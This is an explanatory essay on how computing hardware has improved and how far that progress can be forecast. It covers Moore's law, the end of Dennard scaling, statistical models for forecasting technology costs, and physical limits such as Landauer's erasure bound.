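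In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revisited the trend and attributed the growth so far to larger chips, finer details and layouts that wasted less space. He thought little wasted space was left to recover, so he predicted that by about 1980 the number of components on a chip would double every two years instead of every year. The 18-month figure often attributed to Moore is usually traced to his Intel colleague David House, who was forecasting chip performance.

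The forecast that transistor counts would double every two years has been accurate. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. That is a doubling every 2.05 years. Nvidia's Blackwell had 208 billion transistors in 2024, so the doubling time since the Pentium 4 was just under two years. But Blackwell joins two chips in one package, and counting only one of them gives 2.1 years.

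Moore's law cannot account for all the progress in computing. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell by about 31 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, and chips did not exist for a good part of that period. The law also covers only the number of components on a chip, not their speed. Doubling the number of transistors without changing their speed or the power each one uses would double the heat the chip produces. Moore's law made computers faster for so long because smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power.

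### Why smaller transistors were faster

Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out this relation in 1974. In the transistors on a chip, a voltage on a strip called the gate attracts charge into a channel in the silicon beneath it, and current flows along the channel. A thin layer of insulation separates the gate from the silicon. To switch, the transistor must charge or discharge the next gate, which takes a time of about

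delay = *CV* / *I*

where *C* is the capacitance of the gate (the charge it takes for each volt), *V* the voltage and *I* the current.

Suppose an engineer divides every dimension of the transistor, and its voltage, by a factor *k*. The rest follows in a few steps:

- Capacitance is proportional to the area of the gate divided by the thickness of the insulation. The area falls by *k*² and the thickness by *k*, so *C* falls by *k*.
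- The charge in the channel is *CV*, which falls by *k*². The electric field, voltage divided by distance, stays the same, so the charge moves at the same speed over a channel that is *k* times shorter. The current is charge divided by crossing time, and falls by *k*.
- The delay *CV*/*I* therefore falls by *k*.
- The power of each transistor, *VI*, falls by *k*².
- Each transistor takes up *k*² times less area, so *k*² times as many fit on the chip, and the power per unit of area stays constant.

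With *k* = 1.4, a new generation of chips had about twice as many transistors, ran 40 percent faster and got no hotter. The energy of each switching operation, which is power multiplied by delay, fell by a factor of *k*³, or 2.7. If a generation took two years, this reduction alone would double efficiency about every 17 months, close to the rate that Koomey and colleagues found. Real chips followed the rule only loosely, and manufacturers often lowered the voltage less than it required.

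### Why clock rates stopped rising

The rule leaves out the small current that leaks through a transistor even when it is off, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the closed channel. At room temperature, this leakage falls tenfold for about every 60 millivolts that the gate voltage drops below the threshold at which the channel opens, and real transistors need somewhat more. That figure depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor.

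To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers also had to lower the threshold voltage, and each reduction of 60 millivolts multiplied the leakage by about ten. The leakage was negligible at first, but by the early 2000s a chip had tens of millions of transistors, and their combined leakage had become a serious part of its power consumption. At the same time, the insulation under the gate had thinned to a little over a nanometre, only a few atoms, and electrons began to tunnel through it. Better insulating materials later reduced the tunnelling, but they could not change the effect of heat on the leakage caused by lower threshold voltages.

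Manufacturers therefore stopped lowering the voltage much below one volt. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *f* is the clock rate. If the dimensions shrink by *k* while the voltage stays fixed, *C* still falls by *k*. Raising the clock rate by *k* then leaves each transistor's power unchanged. Since *k*² times as many transistors fit on the chip, the heat per unit of area rises by *k*², which doubles it with each generation. Even at a constant clock rate, it rises by 40 percent. Air and water could not remove heat that was doubling every two years, so designers stopped raising the clock rate.

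Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004 and the stall in clock rates to around 2006. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown in performance growth on the TOP500 list of supercomputers to 2008 and gives the end of Dennard scaling as the apparent cause. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, perhaps twice the rate of 2004. By contrast, in Nordhaus's figures, the typical clock rate in the 1990s was more than 20 times that of the 1980s.

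### More cores and more work per step

Manufacturers still had twice as many transistors to use every two years, so they began to put several complete processors, called cores, on each chip. Campaigne had considered doing work in parallel too expensive, but it was now the cheaper option, and the only one available to most designers.

Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work, so a program in which each step needs the previous step's result gains nothing from a second core. Coyle and Hampton's study shows this limit in SPEC scores: scores for finishing a single task began to improve more slowly around 2005, while scores for throughput kept improving at nearly the old rate until about 2015.

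Another way to use the transistors is to make each instruction act on many numbers at once. Fetching and decoding an instruction often takes more energy than the arithmetic itself, so sharing one instruction among dozens of additions reduces the energy needed for each. Graphics processors take this approach furthest. Engineers designed them to apply the same calculation to every point of an image, and researchers later found that the design also suits training neural networks. Google's tensor processing unit is more specialised still, built to multiply large tables of numbers. In the latest TOP500 list, 291 of the 500 machines use graphics processors or similar accelerators.

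Specialised chips also made it practical to use shorter numbers. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision and a common 16-bit format has 11, so the multiplier for the shorter format can be about 20 times smaller. Shorter numbers also take less memory and less energy to move. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip does about 67 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers and 990 trillion on 16-bit ones, about 15 times as many, without any change in the transistors.

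Whether the speed gained from shorter numbers counts as progress depends on the task. A neural network usually tolerates small rounding errors, while a long physical simulation may not. Some programs can do most of their arithmetic with short numbers and then correct the result to full accuracy, and TOP500 has a separate test for this method. LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s on it, 3.6 times its normal score, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). It placed only fourth because it has no accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. Comparing a recent speed for AI chips with an old 64-bit record therefore overstates how much faster the hardware has become, since part of the gain comes from using shorter numbers.

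### Two supercomputers, twenty years apart

IBM's Blue Gene/L led the TOP500 list in November 2006 and LineShine led it in November 2026. Both scores are for 64-bit Linpack and neither machine has accelerators, so the comparison leaves out lower precision and separate specialised chips. It shows fairly clearly what the other changes contributed:

| | Blue Gene/L, 2006 | LineShine, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
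| Linpack speed, FLOP/s | 280.6 trillion | 2.198 million trillion | 7,800 |
| Processor chips | 65,536 | 45,360 | 0.69 |
| Cores per chip | 2 | 304 | 152 |
| Clock rate | 0.7 GHz | 1.55 GHz | 2.2 |
| Operations per core per clock step | 3.1 | 103 | 34 |
| Power | about 1.4 MW | 42.2 MW | 30 |
| Operations per joule | 200 million | 52 billion | 260 |

Multiplying the ratios for chips, cores, clock rate and operations per step gives the total of 7,800. The clock contributed a factor of 2.2, and even that overstates the general trend, because IBM had chosen a slow clock, while desktop processors of 2006 ran at around 3 gigahertz. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, and since power depends on the square of the voltage, many slow cores can do more work per joule than a few fast ones.

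Nearly all the rest came from putting more arithmetic on each chip. LineShine has fewer processor chips than Blue Gene/L, but each is about 11,000 times as fast. Twenty years of Moore's law would give roughly 1,000 times as many transistors per chip, which together with the faster clock explains a factor of about 2,300. The remaining factor of five probably came from larger processors and from using a greater share of the transistors for arithmetic.

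LineShine also uses much more electricity than Blue Gene/L. Its total power divided by its number of processors is about 930 watts, including memory and connections, compared with 21 watts for Blue Gene/L. Of the 7,800-fold gain, a factor of 30 came from using more power and a factor of 260 from using it more efficiently. A 260-fold improvement in 20 years is a doubling every two and a half years, almost exactly the slower rate that DNV gives. The most efficient machine in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) is KAIROS, a French system much smaller than LineShine, which performs 73 billion operations per joule.

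### Larger budgets

Blue Gene/L belonged to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which now has El Capitan, the second-fastest machine on the list at 1.809 exaflop/s. El Capitan cost about $600 million. In 2002 the US government agreed to pay IBM $290 million for Blue Gene/L and another supercomputer together. If Blue Gene/L accounted for between a third and nearly all of that contract, the laboratory spent two to six times as much on El Capitan and got 6,400 times the speed, or 1,000 to 3,000 times as much speed per dollar.

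That is a far bigger improvement than Coyle and Hampton found for chips over a similar period, about 8 times for ordinary processors and 70 times for graphics processors. Supercomputers had more room to improve, because in 2002 an IBM supercomputer cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer, according to Nordhaus. El Capitan's builders also benefited from using chips that combine ordinary and graphics processors, a technology that the much larger market for games and AI had already made cheap. The tests differ too, since wide arithmetic units raise Linpack scores but many of the programs in SPEC cannot fully use them.

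Budgets have mattered much more in artificial intelligence. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Coyle and Hampton found that from 2015 to 2022, graphics processors gave buyers about 20 percent more computing per dollar each year. If that rate still held, buyers would have to double their spending every year to account for the rest of the growth. The true increase in spending may be smaller, because Coyle and Hampton counted 32-bit operations and left out the gains from computing with shorter numbers.

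This demand has also made TOP500 a less complete record of the fastest machines. Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest since TOP500 began, and the combined speed of all 500 had risen by just 4.4 percent in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Companies were putting most of the new hardware into AI data centres, whose operators rarely run the Linpack test. Epoch AI estimates that the two largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, together have the computing power of 2.1 million H100 chips. That averages about a million per site, which gives each a theoretical maximum of around a thousand billion billion 16-bit operations a second. This is 130 times LineShine's score in the mixed-precision test, although that score is a measured speed.

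## How far ahead can hardware trends be extrapolated?

From 1993 to 2006, the speed of the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list doubled every 1.1 years. If that rate had continued, the leader in November 2026 would be about 300,000 times as fast as Blue Gene/L, the leader in November 2006. LineShine is 7,800 times as fast, so the extrapolation is too high by a factor of 38. Whether that is a large error depends on how unsteady such trends usually are, which researchers have estimated from the cost records of dozens of technologies.

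### Three ways to extend a trend

The simplest method assumes that the cost of a technology changes by the same percentage every year:

*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) e<sup>μ*t*</sup>

where *p* is the cost, *t* the time in years and μ the yearly rate, which is negative when the cost falls. At a rate of −0.3, the cost falls by 26 percent a year and a dollar buys 35 percent more. This extends Moore's law from the number of components on a chip to the cost of anything, and it treats progress as depending only on time.

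Wright's law relates cost to experience instead. In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled:

cost = *A* *x*<sup>−*w*</sup>

where *x* is the number of units ever made and *A* and *w* are constants. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put *w* at 0.85 for transistors, which means that each doubling of the number ever made cut the cost by about 44 percent. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. If so, a large customer could bring prices down sooner by ordering more. Learning would also help to explain why the cryotron lost, since its makers had no small product to practise on. However, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright studied better manufacturing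 of a fixed design, whereas computers have improved largely through new designs.

The two laws usually give nearly the same forecast. If the total number of units ever made grows at a steady rate *r*, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall at the rate *w* × *r*. For transistors, *r* was 0.582 a year and *w* was 0.849, which gives a predicted rate of 0.494, close to the measured 0.498. While production keeps growing steadily, it is therefore impossible to tell from the data whether experience or time better explains the fall in cost. Falling costs may also increase production, because cheaper chips sell in larger numbers.

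Neither law comes with an estimate of its own error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supplied one by treating cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. After an unusually good or bad year, the cost continues from its new level rather than returning to its old trend line.

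Suppose a forecaster has *m* yearly changes on record, averages them to estimate μ, and extends that rate for τ years. Each future year adds a shock with variance *K*², which contributes *K*²τ. The estimated rate is also slightly wrong, with variance *K*²/*m*. That mistake repeats every year, so it contributes *K*²τ²/*m*. In total,

variance of the forecast = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Suppose the computing that a dollar buys has grown at a rate of 0.3 a year for 20 years, with yearly noise *K* of 0.2. Ten years ahead, the central forecast is a gain of e³, or 20 times. The variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.6, so the standard deviation is 0.77, or a factor of 2.2 in either direction. The one-sigma range runs from about 9 to 44 and should contain the outcome about two times in three. Twenty years ahead, the central forecast is about 400 and the range runs from about 110 to 1,400.

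### How such forecasts have performed

Researchers test a forecasting method on past data. They choose a year, hide all later data, make a forecast and compare it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, industrial chemicals and beer, with records of 10 to 39 years.

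Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas. Wright's law forecast best, and a constant yearly rate of improvement did almost as well. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison. Computer hardware improved much faster than most of the other technologies but followed the same kind of curve. The choice of formula mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Errors also grew quickly as forecasts reached further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected their forecasts for solar electricity to be wrong by a factor of two in 2020 and about five in 2030.

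Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on 53 technologies. They estimated each rate from only five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with time in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. The likely reason is that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one, so the shocks do not cancel as well as independent shocks would. For long records and distant forecasts, the correction is to multiply the variance by

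(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

where θ is the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors and makes the variance 1.9 times as large. In the illustration, this widens the ten-year range from 9–44 to 7–58. The average θ that Farmer and Lafond measured directly in the cost records was only about 0.25, so the higher value may also be compensating for other faults in the model.

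Putting their measurements into the corrected formula gives an idea of how far ahead different hardware prices can be forecast:

| Technology | Yearly rate of cost decline | Yearly noise, *K* | Gain per dollar in 10 years | One-sigma range | Years until the range reaches a factor of 10 either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 148 | 46 to 480 | 28 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 90 | 14 to 590 | 14 |
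| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 330 | 59 to 1,900 | 15 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.7 | 50 |

Computer hardware is harder to forecast than solar panels because its price changes are larger and less regular. Across all 53 technologies, those that improved faster also improved less regularly.

These ranges are probably too narrow for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known which technologies to drop. Thin-film memories and cryotrons never sold in large enough numbers to leave a long price record, so they are missing from such tests.

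Longer records gave better forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept shrinking as they increased the number of past changes used from four to 16. The history of computing per dollar shows the same effect. In Nordhaus's data, it doubled every 1.1 years from 1995 to 2006. At that rate, it would have grown 24,000-fold from 2006 to 2022. At the average rate since 1945, a doubling about every 1.4 years, it would have grown 2,200-fold. Coyle and Hampton found gains of about 70-fold for graphics processors and 8-fold for ordinary ones. The forecast from the longer record was much closer, but still too high by a factor of about 30 even for graphics processors.

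If computing per dollar is as noisy as the price of memory chips, the corrected formula applied to the longer record gives a two-sigma range of 20 to 250,000, which should contain about 95 percent of outcomes. The gain for graphics processors falls within this range, but the gain for ordinary processors does not. The comparison is rough because Nordhaus priced whole computers while Coyle and Hampton priced chips, but that difference is too small to explain why the gain for ordinary processors falls outside the range.

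Very long records may not fit a constant rate of progress. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computing progress sped up over the long run, and they suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 products using the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. It still did only slightly better than the constant yearly rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) still call the choice of method an open question in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*

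Both methods have done better than experts, at least for energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* compared forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. The statistical models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also reports that experts are often seriously overconfident. Nearly all the energy forecasts in the comparison underestimated progress, probably in part because governments adopted policies that supported the new technologies. Extrapolations of computer hardware since 2006 have mostly overestimated progress, so the energy results don't justify raising hardware forecasts.

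### Scoring the hardware forecasts

Forecasts of computer hardware have ranged from very accurate to badly wrong:

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Troll, 1954 | A machine with as many parts as the brain would not fit in the Empire State Building | By 2016 single chips had more than 10 billion transistors |
| Armer, 1960 | Films could fit that many elements in a cubic foot | Silicon chips did so |
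| Campaigne, 1962 | Memory cycles of 35 nanoseconds in the laboratory, with little promise of going further | A small silicon memory responded in under 1 nanosecond by 1988 |
| Moore, 1965 | 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 | About half as many |
| Moore, 1975 | The number of components would double every two years | Doubling every 2.05 years from 1971 to 2000 |
| Intel, 1996 | A billion transistors and 10 gigahertz in 2011 | About a billion transistors and just under 4 gigahertz |
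| Industry roadmap, 2001 | Nearly 29 gigahertz in 2016 | A little over 4 gigahertz |

Armer was right about size. Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors in a package a few inches across, about 20 times the ten billion nerve cells that writers of his time attributed to the brain. A transistor does much less than a nerve cell, but five such packages would provide one transistor for each of the trillion connections in *Fortune*'s description of the brain. They would fit easily in a cubic foot, though perhaps not with the equipment needed to remove several kilowatts of heat. But Armer gave no date, so no delay could have proved him wrong. More than fifty years passed before one chip had ten billion transistors, and its switches were made of silicon crystal instead of evaporated film.

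Campaigne underestimated how soon fast memories would reach working machines. His rule of thumb implied about 175 nanoseconds for a memory on sale, but IBM's film memory design of 1965 took 120. He was also wrong that 35 nanoseconds was close to the limit, although he had allowed for completely new techniques, and silicon memory was one. For large memories, however, his figure is still roughly right. A modern DRAM chip needs around 45 nanoseconds after opening one row of bits before it can open another row in the same block. Manufacturers have used smaller cells mainly to increase capacity, from the thousand words of Campaigne's demonstration memory to billions in a memory module today.

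In 1965, Moore boldly used data from only 1959 to 1965 to forecast a roughly thousandfold increase in components per chip over ten years. He later said that the decade had produced nine doublings instead of ten, an error of a factor of two. If component counts were as noisy as transistor prices, six yearly changes would give a one-sigma range of a factor of about 3.5 in either direction, even without the correction for related shocks. Moore therefore did better than the formula would predict. He also understood what had caused the growth, and in 1975 he used that knowledge to predict a slower rate. Extending his first graph to 2000 would have given about two trillion components on a chip, whereas the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

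Intel's 1996 forecast for its 2011 processor was right about transistors but overestimated clock rate. Intel also expected the processor to execute 100 billion instructions a second, and the four cores of a 2011 desktop chip could together do roughly that on simple tests. Intel had planned on a faster clock to reach that speed but had to add cores instead, so a program that could not use several cores ran much more slowly than the forecast implied.

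The 2001 roadmap came from a committee of the world's chip makers, who used it to coordinate their research. It projected clock rates of about 11.5 gigahertz for 2010 and nearly 29 for 2016. In 2000 and 2001, Intel told customers that the Pentium 4 design would eventually reach 10 gigahertz. The company cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version in 2004, and the line ended at 3.8. These forecasters knew far more about chips than any outsider, but they assumed that engineers would find a way around the heat once Dennard scaling ended.

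A shared roadmap can make a forecast of transistor counts more accurate, because each supplier knows when its equipment has to be ready. It could not do the same for clock rates, because coordination among suppliers does not reduce transistor leakage.

### Do trends outlive their components?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of computing, argues that the trend is more reliable than any of the devices behind it. In a 1995 talk, published as Kurzweil (2001) in *Turing’s Prophecy*, he traced a single trend from the card machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He argued that each time one technology reached its limits, another took over. He put the doubling time at 18 months throughout and thought more than enough new technologies were in development to continue the trend for a very long time.

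The line is less straight than he claimed. By his own figures, a dollar bought 100 million times as much memory in 1995 as in 1948, and 16,000 times as much as in 1975. Memory per dollar therefore doubled every 26 months before 1975 and every 17 months afterwards. A constant rate also conflicts with the evidence of acceleration that Farmer and Lafond cite. A forecast from such a curve depends on which part is extended. Over 20 years, doubling every 17 months gives a result about 30 times as large as doubling every 26 months.

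The rate in Kurzweil's talk implies eighteen doublings of computing per dollar between 1995 and 2022, a gain of about 260,000 times. Joining Nordhaus's figures to those of Coyle and Hampton gives a gain of about 70,000 times for buyers who moved to graphics processors and 8,000 times for those who stayed with ordinary processors. The higher figure is within a factor of four of his forecast after 27 years, which is a very good result for such a simple rule. But computing per dollar grew faster than his rate until 2006 and has grown more slowly since, so a forecast that began in 2006 would look much worse.

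Kurzweil's forecasts of particular technologies were less successful. He expected superconducting circuits that produce no heat to arrive in the late 1990s and allow chips with a thousand layers of circuitry. He thought the added layers would provide ten doublings over three decades, and that narrowing the lines on a chip to 40 nanometres would provide another eight. Superconducting circuits contributed nothing to the trend. Flash memory chips now have more than 300 layers of storage cells, but processors still have essentially one layer of transistors. Chip makers did reach 40-nanometre lines, in about 2011, and then made them narrower still. Kurzweil came close on the total because existing technology improved more than he expected, which made up for the successors that never arrived.

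In 1960, cryotrons, magnetic films and phase-locked oscillators were all candidates to replace the transistor. Project Lightning favoured cryotrons and left transistors to others. None of the three replaced the transistor, yet computing per dollar kept rising. This supports Kurzweil's view that a trend does not depend on any one candidate, since a field with several options needs only one of them to work. Someone who had extended the price trend in 1960 without asking which device would continue it would have made a better forecast than the specialists who chose the cryotron.

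Hindsight also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Kurzweil's list runs from relays to tubes to transistors because those devices succeeded. A list made in 1960 would have continued with cryotrons or tunnel diodes. The list also has only about four transitions in a century, and the last is arguably not a change of device, since an integrated circuit is a collection of transistors made together. No new kind of switch has replaced the silicon transistor in the six decades since. When clock rates stalled in the 2000s, small superconducting circuits had already been running far faster for years, yet designers kept silicon and accepted slower progress per dollar.

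Farmer and Lafond's method helps to show why so many promising successors fail. To estimate the chance that a new technology becomes cheaper than an old one, they compare the two forecasts:

probability = Φ(*D* / *S*)

where *D* is the expected advantage of the new technology, measured in logarithms, *S* is the combined standard deviation of the two forecasts, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a new device costs ten times as much as the old one but improves at a rate of 0.6 a year, that both have yearly noise of 0.3, and that both have 20 years of data. If the old device stops improving, the new one has a 99 percent chance of being cheaper after ten years. If the old device keeps improving at 0.45 a year, the chance is only 31 percent. Magnetic films met this problem when core memories became faster and cheaper, and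 IBM's Josephson computer met it when silicon did.

A record of steady improvement may therefore be a better guide than the novelty of the underlying science. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged that MIT's *Technology Review* had forecast poorly in its picks of breakthrough technologies, and suggested that the magazine had probably put too much weight on advances in science. It recommended watching electronic components that had already improved rapidly for decades, such as integrated circuits. In 1962 this approach would have favoured the transistor, which Campaigne said was getting faster every month. It would have missed the transistor in 1948, when the device had no record yet.

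An overall trend can also slow down while most of its parts keep improving. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980, while the cost of installation and other equipment has not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. The researchers expect wind power to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off at about $35. They do not expect solar power to level off in this way, because the cost of the panels and the other costs have both been falling by about 12 percent a year. They forecast that solar power will cost $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050.

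Computers have the same weakness. In the 1960s the slow part was mechanical equipment such as printers. Hobbs pointed out that this equipment would have kept systems expensive even if the electronics were free. Today the slow part is often moving data, which is why LineShine does much worse on HPCG than on Linpack. For programs that mostly wait for memory, the trend in memory speed is a better basis for forecasts than the trend in arithmetic speed.

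## What can no hardware do?

Leakage, which made forecasts of clock rates wrong, limits one kind of device, and another kind might avoid it. Other limits follow from physical laws that apply to every machine. A few follow from mathematics and would hold however fast a machine ran.

### Signals cannot outrun light

Campaigne's 1962 limit of about a gigahertz, for a machine one foot across that waits for every result, still applies. Nvidia's H100 processor runs at 1.83 gigahertz, and light travels 16 centimetres in one of its cycles, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The chip is about three centimetres across, so light could cross it in less than a fifth of a cycle. Signals in the chip take much longer because the resistance and capacitance of its thin wires slow them.

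A supercomputer fills a hall, and light takes 167 nanoseconds to travel 50 metres. A processor at LineShine's clock rate completes about 260 cycles in that time. LineShine works because its processors mostly use data stored nearby and don't wait for each other at every step. Campaigne mentioned such a design, in which a machine takes new steps before earlier results arrive. He thought it might be severely restricted in what it could do, and he knew of nobody who had explored it. The restriction turned out to be tolerable for work that divides into many parts. But if every step of a long calculation needs a result from the far side of the machine, the speed of signals still limits how fast the calculation can run.

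### Erasing a bit costs energy

A logical operation that loses information at temperature *T* must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Rolf Landauer of IBM found this rule in 1961. In the 1950s John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design early computers, had speculated that the minimum applied to every logical operation, but it applies only to those that lose information.

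A NOT gate loses none, because its output reveals its input. An AND gate with an output of 0 could have had any of three pairs of inputs, so anyone who keeps only the output has lost information. But the laws of motion for atoms and electrons never turn two different states into the same state. If the circuit no longer holds the difference between the inputs, something else must hold it, usually the random motion of molecules. Each lost bit therefore raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least *k* ln 2, which at 300 kelvin means heat of at least

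*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules

The rule applies when the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the surroundings have a definite temperature. It doesn't depend on the type of device, so it covers relays and cryotrons as well as transistors.

At 10 kelvin the limit is only 9.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules, a thirtieth of the room-temperature figure. But refrigeration cancels this saving, as it does for ordinary switches. Adding the work of an ideal refrigerator in a room at temperature *T*<sub>a</sub> gives

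*kT* ln 2 + *kT* ln 2 × (*T*<sub>a</sub> − *T*)/*T* = *kT*<sub>a</sub> ln 2

The chip's own temperature cancels out, so erasing a bit costs as much as it would in the warm room.

Cooling takes no energy only where the surroundings are already cold. Garrett (2026) suggests in *Slysh haloes* that advanced civilisations might put their computers far from their stars for this reason, and proposes looking for the waste heat. At 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, an object would settle at about 12 kelvin. But cold objects radiate very weakly, and at 12 kelvin it takes 425 square metres of radiator to shed each watt. Shedding the 2,700 watts of an Nvidia GB200 would take more than a square kilometre.

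*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) studies a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor whose position can store a bit. Using a very sensitive magnetic microscope, it reports losses below Landauer's limit of *kT* ln 2. This does not break the limit, because moving a vortex need not erase anything. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) estimates from simulations that flipping the bit at −269°C would take about five times the limit, excluding refrigeration. Including the large helium liquefier in Tolpygo's figures, the total would be about 25 times the room-temperature limit. That is still very little energy, but it covers only one bit and none of the wiring that a working memory needs.

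### Operations per kilogram

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a given amount of matter can compute. In 1962 Hans Bremermann argued that no computer can process more than *c*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>, bits a second for each kilogram of its mass, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. He counted the whole mass as energy, using *E* = *mc*², and assumed that sending a bit in time *t* takes about *h*/*t* of energy. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time, which does not determine how long it takes to measure an energy.

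Lloyd's limit has a firmer basis. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* above its lowest state needs at least *h*/(4*E*) seconds to reach a state fully distinguishable from its initial one. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can make at most 4*E*/*h* flips a second. For one kilogram, this comes to 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more gates does not help, because each gate then works more slowly.

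Lloyd called this machine the "ultimate laptop". To reach its limit, it would have to turn all its matter into energy and use all of it for logic. Its memory would resemble a plasma at about 590 million kelvin, which the user would need to control completely. Correcting errors would produce heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, the laptop would have to take in and give off 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

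He also calculated how many operations a kilogram of ordinary matter might perform. It contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and could change it 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, the kilogram would perform 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. The transistors in an H100 switch about 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times a second in total, assuming that a tenth of them switch in each cycle.

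Most machines would reach the limit on erasure much earlier. If each of those 10<sup>40</sup> operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts, more than 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At that temperature, a computer with one kilowatt of power can erase at most 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> bits a second, whatever its mass.

### How much better can silicon get?

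An H100 uses 700 watts. At 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> switchings a second, each switching uses about 48 attojoules, including the energy that charges the wires. This is about 17,000 times the Landauer limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated the gap at about 1,000 times, under the pessimistic assumption that every transistor discards a bit at each step, and calculated that it could close in less than 18 years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. At the slower rate of improvement since 2000, closing a gap of 17,000 times would take about 36 years.

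Silicon will probably stop improving before then. If a switch held its state with only the Landauer energy, thermal noise would keep flipping it. The chip also has to charge the wires between switches, and these wires already use much of its energy. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated the energy of an operation as

energy = *N* (*Q* + *C*<sub>L</sub>*LV*²)

where each of the *N* transistors that switch loses an energy *Q* and charges one wire. They estimated the best value that each quantity might reach:

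| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| *N*, switchings for one operation on 4-bit numbers | 30 to 3,000 |
| *Q*, energy lost in each switching | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules |
| *C*<sub>L</sub>, capacitance of the wire | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre |
| *L*, average length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower end of *N* comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at once. The upper end allows ten times as many transistors for control and assumes that all of them switch. Wire capacitance has stayed at about 200 picofarads per metre for at least 15 years, so a tenfold improvement is optimistic.

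Ho and colleagues drew values from these ranges at random many times. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, with a one-sigma range of a factor of five either way. They assumed that an operation on 16-bit numbers uses 16 times as much energy, which puts the ceiling at about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, with a one-sigma range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.6 years from the H100's launch in 2022, it would reach the central estimate around 2042, and the low and high ends of the range around 2036 and 2048.

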